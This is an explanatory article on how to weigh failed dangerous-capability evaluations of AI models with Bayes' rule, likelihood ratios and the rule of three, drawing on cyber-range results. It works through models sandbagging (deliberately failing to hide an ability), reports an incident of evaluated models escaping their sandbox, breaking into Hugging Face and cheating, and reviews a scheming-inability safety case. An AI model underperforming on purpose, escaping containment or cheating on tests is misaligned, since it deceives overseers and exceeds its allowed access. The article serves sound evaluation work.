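# Bayesian likelihood ratios for failed attempts to elicit a dangerous capability

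## What is being inferred when a model fails a test for a dangerous capability?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause severe harm, such as breaking into a company's network or guiding a novice through the production of a biological weapon. AI developers run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and specialist firms run them too. When a model fails, the failure is evidence that it lacks the capability. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely a model with the capability would be to fail the same test. One failure is strong evidence if capable models almost always pass, and it becomes weaker the more often they fail. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs how a new result should change a belief, expresses this strength as a number called the likelihood ratio.

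*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes three common test designs. Some assessments compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that its developer already judged safe enough to release. Others test for a particular skill that experts consider a bottleneck, such as the laboratory technique a novice would need to make a biological weapon. The most elaborate simulate a long stretch of an attack. Novices work through a stand-in for the dangerous steps, with and without the model, and the evaluators compare how often they succeed. Depending on the design, a null result, in which no attempt showed the capability, may be a score below the older model's, a bottleneck that the model does not remove, or a group of novices who do no better with the model than without it.

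### Elicitation and the null result

A model's performance on a test depends heavily on how the testers handle it. A model that fails when given only a bare question may succeed once it has a computer terminal, more computing power and well-written instructions. Elicitation is the attempt to get the model's best performance by such means. Testers rewrite the prompts, build software around the model that lets it run commands and use tools ("scaffolding"), or train it further on the task ("fine-tuning"). They often use a version without safeguards, or a "helpful-only" version that its developer trained to comply with requests, so that they don't mistake a refusal for an inability.

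*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, breaks a capability evaluation into four steps. The evaluator specifies a measure of risk, such as the number of backdoors (hidden weaknesses) that a model inserts into a company's code in a month, and chooses a proxy task that resembles the dangerous one or contains easier parts of it. The evaluator then elicits the model's best performance on the proxy task and extrapolates from it to the original measure of risk. A null result describes only the model's performance on the proxy task, so any claim about harm in the world also depends on the extrapolation. The post defines elicitation more ambitiously than most testers would, as a procedure that aims to put an upper bound on what the model might achieve, but it calls whether a given effort reached that bound "a messy empirical question".

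In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a null result in its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers two "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks for the model to attack. The model completed one, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human an estimated 20 hours, in 3 of 10 attempts. It did not complete the other, "Cooling Tower", which centres on operational technology, the kind of system that runs industrial equipment. AISI cautioned that this failure does not necessarily show that the model is bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck on the range's ordinary IT sections. AISI also noted that it had capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), and that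 the model's performance on the ranges was still improving as it approached that cap.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, meaning a later saved version of the same model, completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. The newer checkpoint was a stronger model, so its success doesn't show that the April result was wrong. Its successes on the corporate range also rose from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10, and AISI treats the change as a real jump in ability between versions. The April checkpoint may have lacked the capability altogether, or it may have had it to a degree that the April test missed. The published figures are consistent with both possibilities, and a Bayesian treatment assigns a probability to each.

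Other null results from 2026 are similar. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range on which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, with its cyber safeguards switched off, while two newer OpenAI models succeeded in every run that they completed. Their success rules out one explanation for the failures, that the range was impossible to solve. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular reports setting GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges against real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol 34, but neither solved any in the top difficulty class, "Elite". Irregular carefully concludes that the capabilities its testers observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This describes what happened in the test, and inferring from it that GPT-6 Astra cannot attack hardened targets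 would be a much stronger claim.

### Four things that fix the hypothesis

An evaluator can put a probability on "the model is capable" only after defining what would make that statement true. The definition has to specify the task, the success rate that matters, the actor using the model, and the time and resources that actor has.

Of these, the task is the easiest to get subtly wrong, because the test almost always measures something close to the capability people worry about rather than the capability itself. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis 2026) gives the example of a model that can spot errors planted in published laboratory protocols, which does not show that it can help a user rescue a failed experiment. Whether a model appears able to help a novice recover a virus can also depend on whether the test is done on paper or at the bench. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation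 for Beginners*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a 153-participant laboratory trial in which access to models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work.

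Whether a model counts as capable also depends on the success rate required. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on the corporate range, which makes it capable if the standard is occasional success. That may be enough for an attacker who can easily retry. By a standard of 80%, it almost certainly was not capable under those conditions, because a model with a true success rate of 80% would have less than a one in a thousand chance of three or fewer successes in ten independent attempts. The standard also affects how easily a test can miss the capability. If "capable" means succeeding one time in ten, a model that only just qualifies will fail a single attempt nine times out of ten, however good the elicitation.

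The actor matters because actors start with different resources. CSIS describes a gate, the point at which a specified harmful outcome becomes feasible for a specified actor, and a ladder of expertise, money, materials and access that the actor climbs to reach it. A state programme already has most of these resources, a novice has almost none, and the model supplies some of what is missing. The same model can therefore make the outcome feasible for the state programme while leaving it far out of the novice's reach. Developers' safety frameworks usually name the actor for this reason. A typical threshold, according to the Frontier Model Forum, is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In some cases the relevant actor is the model itself, working without a human user.

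Resources and time can affect the result just as much. In the tests it uses to track progress over the years, AISI deliberately limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, which is fairly low, so that results stay comparable. Under that limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks in the set on every attempt. It fell short of that on the sixth, but solved it on every attempt too once the testers lifted the limit. An evaluator who required reliable success on the sixth task would have called the same model incapable with the small budget and capable without it.

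A well-formed capability claim therefore specifies a task, a success rate, a budget and an actor. For example, AISI estimates that, under its own test conditions and with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on hacking problems that take a human expert 16 minutes, provided the problems resemble those in its test set. This claim leaves only the actor implicit (in effect, AISI's own testers with a simple scaffold). A similar hypothesis for the Cooling Tower result would be that the April checkpoint, used by a team with AISI's skills and tools, with network access already gained and 100 million tokens per attempt, would complete the range at least one time in ten. The one-in-ten rate is invented, since AISI's post names no required rate, but the hypothesis needs some rate before it can be true or false.

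*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), a guide to designing such tests, says that a threshold can take various forms, such as a test score or a number of vulnerabilities found from a given list, but that evaluators should agree on it in the design phase and not argue about it during the evaluation. Fixing the threshold in advance also matters for Bayesian inference. If the evaluators change it after seeing the result, their prior probability applies to one hypothesis and the evidence to another, and combining the two doesn't give the probability of either hypothesis.

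### What users could extract, and what the model might do

Even once the task and the success rate are settled, a null result can serve two different purposes. Redwood Research calls them human-bounding and generalization-bounding elicitation, and their techniques overlap almost completely. Human-bounding elicitation is used to estimate how much a human adversary could get out of the model by prompting it, building tools around it or fine-tuning it. Generalization-bounding elicitation is used to estimate how dangerously the model itself might perform in deployment, where some inputs may bring out behaviour that the test did not.

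In the human-bounding case, a "red team" of testers stands in for the attackers, and the assessment compares the two groups' labour and skill. The post's example is a red team of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber the lone-wolf terrorists who might try to misuse the model and are probably each more skilled. If the contractors cannot extract the capability, the terrorists most likely cannot either. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, accept this reasoning in principle but stress that it is demanding, because the evaluators must outperform the attackers. That is plausible against amateurs and doubtful against a well-funded state. Testers can gain an advantage from fine-tuning or from versions of the model without safety training, but they lose it if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, the numerical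 parameters needed to run or modify it. The comparison also becomes less reliable over time. Redwood Research restricts the argument to deployments in which the model and its surroundings stay fixed, because no red team can match everything that the research community will invent later.

The generalization-bounding case depends on whether the model showed in the test what it could do elsewhere, since there is no human opponent for the testers to outnumber. The model might fall short in the test for several reasons. It might sandbag, meaning deliberately underperform to hide its ability. It might still be averse to harmful tasks even after helpful-only training. Or it might imitate how a human would approach the problem when a very different strategy would suit it better. Redwood Research suggests testing a substitute model that developers build to represent the worst the real one might plausibly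 do.

Suppose the 100 contractors spend three months on a model and never obtain a working attack. This is strong evidence that a lone amateur couldn't get one out of the model, because the contractors will have tried almost anything an amateur would try. It is weaker evidence, perhaps much weaker, that the model couldn't carry out an attack by itself once deployed, since the model may have been deliberately underperforming despite three months of skilled prompting. Barnett and Thiergart make the same distinction. For misuse, evaluators need to consider only what humans can elicit, whereas a misaligned system (one with aims that its developers did not intend) might draw on abilities that the evaluators never found. Capability tests can't settle whether it would use them, because that depends on the model's propensities.

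### Counting a hundred models

As an example with invented figures, suppose that 100 models look alike to an evaluator before the test, and that 40 of them are capable in some fully specified sense. The evaluator does not know which 40, so each model has a 40% probability of being capable before its test result is known. This is the prior probability, π.

Now the evaluator tests all 100 models. The test detects the capability in 60% of the models that have it, so its sensitivity, s, is 0.6. The other 40% of capable models yield a null result, so the miss rate, 1 − s, is 0.4. Suppose also that the test never reports the capability in a model that lacks it, so the false-positive rate, f, is zero.

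| | Test shows the capability | Null result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Not capable | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

In all, 76 models fail, and 16 of those are capable. The posterior probability that a model is capable, given that it failed, is therefore 16/76, or about 21%. The null result roughly halves the evaluator's initial estimate of 40%, but still leaves a substantial chance that the model is capable.

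The miss rate and the posterior probability are easy to confuse because both involve the same 16 models. The miss rate is the share of capable models that fail, 16 out of 40, or 40%. The posterior is the share of failing models that are capable, 16 out of 76, or about 21%. Someone who hears that a test "misses 40% of capable models" and concludes that a failing model has a 40% chance of being capable has confused the two. The posterior can be higher or lower than the miss rate because it also depends on how common capable models were to begin with.

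### Bayes' rule in odds form

The same calculation is shorter with odds. The odds that a model is capable are the probability that it is capable divided by the probability that it is not, so a prior of 40% gives odds of 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back into a probability.

Write C for "the model is capable" and N for "the test gave a null result". Bayes' rule in its usual form gives the probability of each hypothesis after the result:

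P(C | N) = P(N | C) × P(C) / P(N)

P(not C | N) = P(N | not C) × P(not C) / P(N)

Here P(C | N) means the probability of C given N. Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(N), the overall probability of a null result, and leaves

posterior odds = prior odds × P(N | C) / P(N | not C).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio: the probability of the result if the model is capable, divided by its probability if the model is not. For a null result both parts are already to hand. A capable model fails with probability 1 − s. A model that is not capable fails unless the test wrongly credits it with the capability, so it fails with probability 1 − f. Hence

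likelihood ratio of a null result = (1 − s)/(1 − f).

In the example this is 0.40/1, or 0.4. Prior odds of 0.67 times 0.4 give posterior odds of 0.27, which is a probability of 21%, the same answer as the count. A ratio of 1 would mean that capable and incapable models fail equally often, in which case the failure is no evidence at all. The closer the ratio comes to 0, the more a failure lowers the odds. (Successes follow a different ratio, and usually a far more lopsided one.)

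False positives weaken a null result slightly. If the test wrongly passed 5% of the incapable models, 57 of the 60 would fail instead of all 60, the ratio would rise to 0.40/0.95, or 0.42, and the posterior would rise to 22%. Cheating can cause such errors. CSIS describes an incident, disclosed by OpenAI in July 2026, in which models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment, broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained information that helped them cheat. A scorer who accepted stolen solutions would credit a model with tasks it had not solved, although the break-in would itself be fairly good evidence of hacking ability.

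The odds form separates what the evaluator believed before the test (the prior odds) from what the test contributed (the likelihood ratio). People tend to argue about the two together. Two evaluators who start with probabilities of 10% and 80% that the model has the capability can agree that the likelihood ratio is 0.4 and still end at about 4% and 62%, because their priors differ.

However, the ratio depends on the test as well as the model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the same expression for a choice between "elevated risk" and "acceptable risk", and points out that the rates in it also depend on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling method. Changing any of these changes the ratio even if the model stays the same, so a sensitivity figure applies only to a particular test for a particular hypothesis.

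This is why the contractors' three fruitless months are stronger evidence against one capability than against the other. Suppose, again for illustration, that their effort would have exposed 90% of the models from which a lone amateur could extract the attack, but only 30% of those that could carry it out by themselves in deployment. With no false positives, the likelihood ratios for a null result are 0.1 and 0.7. From a prior of 40% in both cases, the null result lowers the probability that an amateur could extract the attack to about 6%, but lowers the probability that the model could carry it out by itself only to about 32%.

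## Why does a failure count as evidence, and why does it usually count for less than a success?

In every example so far, a null result has lowered the probability that the model is capable. A short proof shows that this happens with any test that capable models pass more often than incapable ones do.

### The expected posterior equals the prior

Write D for "the test detected the capability", and keep C for "the model is capable" and N for a null result. Every test ends in either D or N, so the probability of C splits into two parts:

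P(C) = P(C | D) × P(D) + P(C | N) × P(N)

The left side is the prior. The right side is the average of the two possible posteriors, each weighted by the probability of the result that leads to it. So before the test, the evaluator's expected posterior equals the prior. Statisticians call this the law of total expectation. Writers on AI risk tend to use the name from Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*.

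An average of two different numbers lies between them. So if both results are possible and a success would raise the probability above the prior, a failure must lower it. Rearranging the equation gives the sizes of the two movements as well:

[P(C | D) − P(C)] × P(D) = [P(C) − P(C | N)] × P(N)

A success raises the probability that the model has the capability, and a failure lowers it. The rise times the chance of a success equals the fall times the chance of a failure, so if successes are rare, the rise must be much larger than the fall.

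In an illustrative test, the prior π is 0.5, the sensitivity s is 0.3 and the false-positive rate f is 0.01. The chance of a success is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.155, and the chance of a failure is 0.845. A success raises the probability that the model is capable to 0.15/0.155, or 0.97, while a failure lowers it only to 0.35/0.845, or 0.41. The average of these two probabilities, weighted by the chance of each result, is 0.155 × 0.97 + 0.845 × 0.41, which equals the prior of 0.5 apart from rounding.

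This limits how reassuring an expected failure can be. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has the capability and a 95% chance that it will fail the test. A success could raise the probability of the capability by at most 50 points, so a failure can lower it by at most 50 × 0.05/0.95 points, or about 2.6. If a developer schedules a test because the model is bound to fail, the developer will learn almost nothing from the failure.

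### Measuring both results in bits

In the example, the likelihood ratio of a success is s/f, or 30, and the ratio of a failure is (1 − s)/(1 − f), or 0.71. Because the first raises the odds and the second lowers them, they are easier to compare as base-2 logarithms, which are measured in bits. Each bit of evidence doubles or halves the odds. The success provides 4.9 bits in favour of capability and the failure provides 0.5 bits against it, so the success is nearly ten times as strong when measured in bits.

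The success is strong evidence because incapable models almost never pass, but the failure is weak evidence because 70% of capable models fail too. Cutting the false-positive rate from 0.01 to 0.001 would raise the likelihood ratio for a success from 30 to 300 but leave the ratio for a failure at about 0.70, so only a more sensitive test can make a failure much stronger evidence.

Forecasters reacted to one null result in roughly this way during the Covid pandemic. *Addendum To "No Evidence" Post*, from the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a study that failed to find that a new variant was less lethal, which a headline reported as "no evidence". On the prediction site Metaculus, the consensus probability of lower lethality fell from 72% to 63%, then rose to 80%. If the study alone caused the drop, the forecasters gave it a likelihood ratio of about 0.66, or 0.6 bits of evidence against lower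 lethality.

These lopsided results don't bias the test towards finding models capable. Wagenmakers, in *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result*, explains a theorem from a 2025 preprint with Raoul Grasman that when two hypotheses start out equally likely, the expected posterior for the true one is the same whichever it is. In the example, if the model is capable, the evaluator's probability for "capable" rises to 0.97 three times in ten and falls to 0.41 seven times in ten, which averages 0.58. If the model is not capable, the probability for "not capable" nearly always rises to 0.59 and very occasionally drops to 0.03, which also averages 0.58. The test therefore moves belief towards the truth by the same amount on average in both cases, but for a capable model it usually moves belief slightly the wrong way and occasionally makes a large move the right way.

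### When a failure is the stronger evidence

A success outweighs a failure when s/f is larger than (1 − f)/(1 − s). Multiplying out and factorising gives (s − f)(1 − s − f) > 0. For any test worth running, s is larger than f, so the condition reduces to f < 1 − s. A success is therefore stronger evidence than a failure if false positives are rarer than misses, and weaker evidence if they are more common.

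Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, state the same condition for even priors, using the example of testing a drug for toxicity. They note that clinical and psychological tests often meet it. Tests for dangerous capabilities probably meet it more often still, since a model rarely completes a long attack by luck, while a capable one has many ways to fail. But the order can reverse, as these illustrative rates show:

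| Test | s | f | Ratio, success | Ratio, failure | Bits, success | Bits, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.30 | 0.01 | 30 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| Very sensitive test | 0.99 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.011 | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| Test with leaked answers | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Test that nearly every model passes | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Test that both kinds pass equally often | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

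The very sensitive test misses only one capable model in a hundred, so a failure is surprising if the model is capable. Leaked answers also make a failure count for more than a success, but for a different reason. If the solutions were in the training data, half the incapable models might pass by recalling them, so a pass would mean little, while a model that failed despite the leak would probably lack the skill. Careless grading has the same effect, because a grader who accepts plausible but wrong answers raises f.

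The rates in the last two rows come from Kaur, who uses them to argue that a red team's success rate is the wrong measure of its worth. If a procedure draws harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones, neither its success nor its failure is evidence of whether a model is safe.

Kaur also reports a case in which a failure counts for more than a success, although both results favour the lower harm rate. The case compares a worrying harm rate of 1% with an acceptable rate of 0.5% on a benchmark of 520 prompts. Finding no harmful outputs gives 3.8 bits of evidence for the acceptable rate, and finding one gives 2.8. As Kaur acknowledges, a single harmful output favours the lower rate because a model with a 1% harm rate should produce about five. At a tenth of those rates, a single harmful output counts against the model by 0.6 bits, while finding none counts in its favour by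 only 0.4. By Kaur's formulas, if the acceptable rate is half the worrying rate, the two results point in opposite directions and the failure is stronger only when the worrying rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

### "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence"

The proof seems to contradict a slogan that scientists often repeat, "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence." Donald Rumsfeld used it as US Secretary of Defense when United Nations inspectors failed to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, and the astronomer Carl Sagan used it about extraterrestrial intelligence. Taken literally, the slogan is false whenever s exceeds f, but several of its defenders mean a different and better claim.

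In medicine, *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) objects to calling a clinical trial "negative" because it found no statistically significant difference between treatments, since the trial may have been too small to detect one. One trial compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins in 100 patients, although its designers had calculated that it needed 1,800. If the difference they cared about was real, the trial had a 5% chance of reaching significance. By convention, a trial also has a 5% chance of reaching significance when there is no difference. So s and f were both about 0.05, the likelihood ratio of the null result was 1, and the result was not evidence either way. The researchers nevertheless concluded that the treatments were equally effective.

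Altman and Bland's other main example, which is less extreme, shows how badly a simple count of results can mislead. Only 5 of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks reached significance, and doctors were slow to appreciate the treatment as a result, yet the pooled data showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. If we take 5/24 as a rough sensitivity and 0.05 as the false-positive rate, each non-significant trial has a likelihood ratio of 0.83 and each significant one a ratio of 4.2. Multiplied together, the 24 ratios favour the drugs by about 39 to 1, because each of the nineteen failures counts only slightly against them and the five successes count strongly in their favour. This figure is generous, since the sensitivity comes from the same trials and the calculation treats them as independent and alike.

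In probability theory, failing to see something that would have supported a hypothesis always lowers that hypothesis's probability, as Yudkowsky's essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* explains. The essay distinguishes this from proof. A capable model may pass a test, but it does not follow that a model that fails is incapable. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes the same point about AI, noting that a failed performance does not necessarily imply that the underlying competence is missing. The failure can still be strong evidence that it is missing.

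*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) sets out the conditions under which absence of evidence is evidence of absence. The investigator must not already be certain of the hypothesis, must be looking for something that is more likely if the hypothesis is true, and must take all the background knowledge into account. In Stephens's example, finding no bear tracks around a cabin is evidence that no bear came by, unless a friend staying there likes to cover up tracks, in which case there would be none either way. The investigator must also have looked, so a developer's statement that it has "no evidence that the model can do this" is not evidence that it can't if the developer never ran the test.

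Even people who accept the theorem disagree about how much it matters. The philosopher Elliott Sober charitably read the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" as a loose way of saying that absent evidence is often very weak evidence. Pruss (2016), in *Absence of evidence is evidence of absence*, reads it the same way. When a commenter objected that not seeing a small spider in a room is no evidence that there isn't one, Pruss replied that it at least lowers the probability of a giant spider, and so of a spider. The same reasoning applies to AI models because their capabilities come in degrees. A single failed attempt may barely affect the probability that a model succeeds one time in ten, but it greatly lowers the probability that the model succeeds nine times in ten, and so lowers the total probability that the model is capable.

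Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, replied to Sober that absent evidence is evidence, but not objective evidence, because people cannot agree on its strength. They discuss a search for fossils of an intermediate species. If the species never existed, nobody will find its fossil, so a single find proves that it existed, whatever anyone thinks about the odds of fossilisation. If the expedition finds nothing, the conclusion depends on how likely a real species was to leave a fossil where the expedition dug, and experts can differ widely about that.

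Capability tests have the same structure. Suppose two evaluators both start with a 50% probability that the model has the capability and agree that f is 0.01, but one thinks the test's sensitivity is 0.1 and the other thinks it is 0.9. After a success, their probabilities are 91% and 99%, so they nearly agree for most purposes. After a failure, their probabilities are 48% and 9%. Their disagreement about sensitivity therefore matters much more after a failure than after a success.

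Something similar happened in a review of a Google DeepMind safety case, a structured argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) considered scoring the failed tests with likelihood ratios but left point estimates out of their main text, partly because the inputs were "highly subjective". They also worried that the tests overlapped and might not carry over to real use. They judged in words that the failures gave moderate support to the claim that the model does badly on tasks of that kind, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in deployment. Strevens's argument describes their difficulty well. It doesn't follow that evaluators should ignore null results. Strevens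 set out to interpret the slogan without defending it, and concedes that the strict view may go too far. Measuring a test's sensitivity would remove some of the subjectivity.

Logicians have had their own version of the dispute since John Locke, under the name "argument from ignorance". The textbook fallacy is "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't". "This drug is safe, because no one has found any side effects" has much the same form, but it can be reasonable after thorough trials. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, concluded that the textbook examples are weak arguments, not invalid ones. The strength of such an argument depends on whether the search would have found something if it were there. A railway timetable lists every stop, so its miss rate is close to zero, and if it doesn't list Hatfield among a train's stops, we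 can conclude that the train doesn't stop there.

Ordinary people seem to reason this way too. In one experiment by Hahn and colleagues, 73 students and staff at Cardiff University read short dialogues and rated how convinced a character should be, from 0 to 10. Arguments for a claim averaged 4.53, slightly more than the 4.27 for arguments against it. The source's reliability mattered far more, with arguments from reliable sources averaging 5.58 and those from unreliable sources 3.21.

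Brewer argues in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* that the probabilistic account can't explain why scientists who study the deep past appeal to missing evidence even when they had little expectation of finding any. Brewer thinks the appeal is worthwhile because it directs them to related hypotheses they can investigate. Failed elicitation attempts can be useful in the same way. When Mythos Preview failed the Cooling Tower range, AISI looked at where the model got stuck, which was informative whatever the likelihood ratio. This is a reason to investigate failures, but it leaves open how much a failure should change the probability that the model has the capability.

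### When a null result is no evidence at all

Some writers on AI make a stronger claim than the slogan. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that behavioural tests put no upper bound on a model's capability unless the model cooperates. Kaur says that when the behaviour is rare, a null result has a likelihood ratio of about 1 "whatever n is", where n is the number of trials.

The ratio is near 1 only where the miss rate is close to 1 − f. This was true of the bleeding trial, and it is true of a test that requires something no current model would do in the time allowed. But it depends on the particular test, and Kaur's own figures show that the rarity of harmful outputs isn't enough to guarantee a ratio near 1. A model that produces a harmful output on one prompt in a thousand has a 59% chance of producing none over 520 prompts. If an incapable model never produces one, the ratio is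 0.59, and it keeps falling as the number of prompts grows.

Concealment is the harder case, because a model that hides its ability perfectly fails every time. Suppose that 50 of 100 models are incapable, 40 are capable and try their best, and 10 are capable and deliberately fail. A test with no false positives detects the capability in 30 of the 40 that try. The 70 models that fail are the 50 incapable ones, the 10 that tried but were missed, and the 10 that concealed their ability. A failure therefore lowers the probability that a model is capable from 50% to 29% (20/70), but raises the probability that it is concealing its ability from 10% to 14% (10/70).

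After a null result, an evaluator can correctly become more suspicious that the model is sandbagging and still less confident that it is capable. Confusing these two changes leads to the mistake of treating the failure as evidence for capability. Yudkowsky's essay illustrates this mistake with an episode from 1942, when Earl Warren, the California politician, told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", since it suggested that they were waiting for a coordinated strike. A lack of sabotage might make a patient conspiracy more likely relative to an impatient one, but it makes it less likely that there is any conspiracy at all. To treat a failure as evidence for capability, the evaluator would have to think that capable models fail more often than incapable ones, and would then have to treat a success as reassuring.

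Concealment limits how far failures can lower the probability that a model is capable. If better elicitation caught all 40 of the capable models that try, 60 null results would remain, and 10 of them would still come from capable models. Elicitation that the concealing models can withstand therefore can't lower the probability below 10/60, or 17%. To get lower, the evaluator needs a method that defeats the concealment, or a separate reason to think that fewer than 10 of the 100 models would attempt to conceal the capability.

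## How much do more attempts add?

An evaluator who doubts the result of one failed attempt can have the model try again. Repeated attempts raise the test's sensitivity, because a capable model that fails once may succeed later. How much they raise it depends on why the model failed.

### Independent attempts with a fixed chance of success

Suppose that every capable model succeeds on each attempt with probability p, and that the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one doesn't change the chances of the next. A capable model then fails n times in a row with probability

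miss rate = (1 − p)^n.

If p is 0.05, the miss rate is 95% after one attempt, 36% after 20 and 4.6% after 60. With no false positives, the miss rate is also the likelihood ratio of the null result, so a 50% prior that the model has the capability falls to 49%, 26% and 4.4%. Each failure, from the first to the sixtieth, multiplies the odds by 0.95.

Tests of long tasks tend to have far fewer than 60 attempts. On the 32-step corporate range that Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts, AISI gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ten attempts each at the full budget of 100 million tokens, and several older models five. None of these other models finished the range. A model with a true success rate of one in four would fail ten times in a row 5.6% of the time, and five times in a row 24% of the time. A model that succeeds one time in ten would fail all ten attempts 35% of the time, so ten failures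 are only weak evidence against a success rate that low. The average number of steps completed also shows how far short a model fell, which the number of finished runs does not. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps, and Mythos Preview averaged 22.

In AISI's tests, the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint completed Cooling Tower, the industrial range, in 3 of 10 attempts. By the same arithmetic, a model with a true success rate of 30% would fail ten attempts in a row only 2.8% of the time. If the April checkpoint also had ten attempts, its failure is fairly strong evidence that it was weaker than the newer one under those conditions.

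### What the rule of three bounds

Medical researchers often face the reverse problem, where they have seen no cases of a side effect in n patients and want to know how common it could still be. The upper 95% confidence limit on the side effect's probability is the value of p for which (1 − p)^n equals 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the limit is about 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out this result, known as the rule of three, in a medical journal in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons for n above 30. With fewer trials, the rule's limit is too high. For ten failures it gives 30% when the exact limit is 26%, and for five it gives 60% when the exact limit is 45%.

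Testers can also use the formula to plan how many trials to run. *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) applies it to software that estimates the ages of customers buying restricted goods. To have 95% confidence that the software makes a given error less than 5% of the time, a tester needs ln(0.05)/ln(0.95), or 58.4, error-free trials, which the paper rounds up to 60. A limit of 0.5% requires about 600 trials, and a limit of 0.2% requires about 1,500.

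Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example shows how little a clean record can mean. An X-ray contrast agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new agent has caused none in its first 167. The rule puts the new agent's risk at no more than 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known risk. If the new agent were as risky as the old, there would still be a 78% chance of no reactions in 167 patients.

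For an AI model, the rule bounds the success rate per attempt, with the same set-up and the same kind of task. It does not bound what an attacker could achieve by persisting. Sixty failures are compatible with a success rate of 1%, and an attacker who makes 100 attempts at that rate has a 63% chance of at least one success. The bound also does not carry over to different inputs. Kaur points out that harmful behaviour could be concentrated on prompts that are very rare in the test and very common in use, so a test that found no harmful behaviour would put no limit on harm in use.

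The 95% means that if the model's true success rate were above the limit, a run of n failures would occur less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the rate lies below the limit, which the evaluator needs a prior to calculate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show that the choice of prior matters a great deal when there are no successes. If every success rate p is equally likely at the start, p has a 95% probability of lying below about 3/(n + 1), which is nearly the same as the limit from the rule of three. Other standard "uninformative" priors can put this bound arbitrarily close to zero. A prior centred on the old agent's risk puts it at 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three.

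Winkler and colleagues also warn against using the upper limit as a cautious estimate in later calculations. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule's upper limit as the false-positive rate understated the chance that she had the disorder, giving 1.8%. The average of the posterior distribution, which is the right input for that calculation, gave 5.3%. An evaluator would make the same mistake by testing 30 incapable models, seeing no false positives, and using the upper limit of 10% as f. A later success would then look like much weaker evidence of a dangerous capability than it is.

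### Exact and sequential tests

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) uses a formal hypothesis test to assess whether a capability is absent. The evaluator sets a threshold success rate, runs n independent attempts, and checks whether the number of successes is low enough to conclude that the true rate is below the threshold. The test is exact, so it remains valid for small samples.

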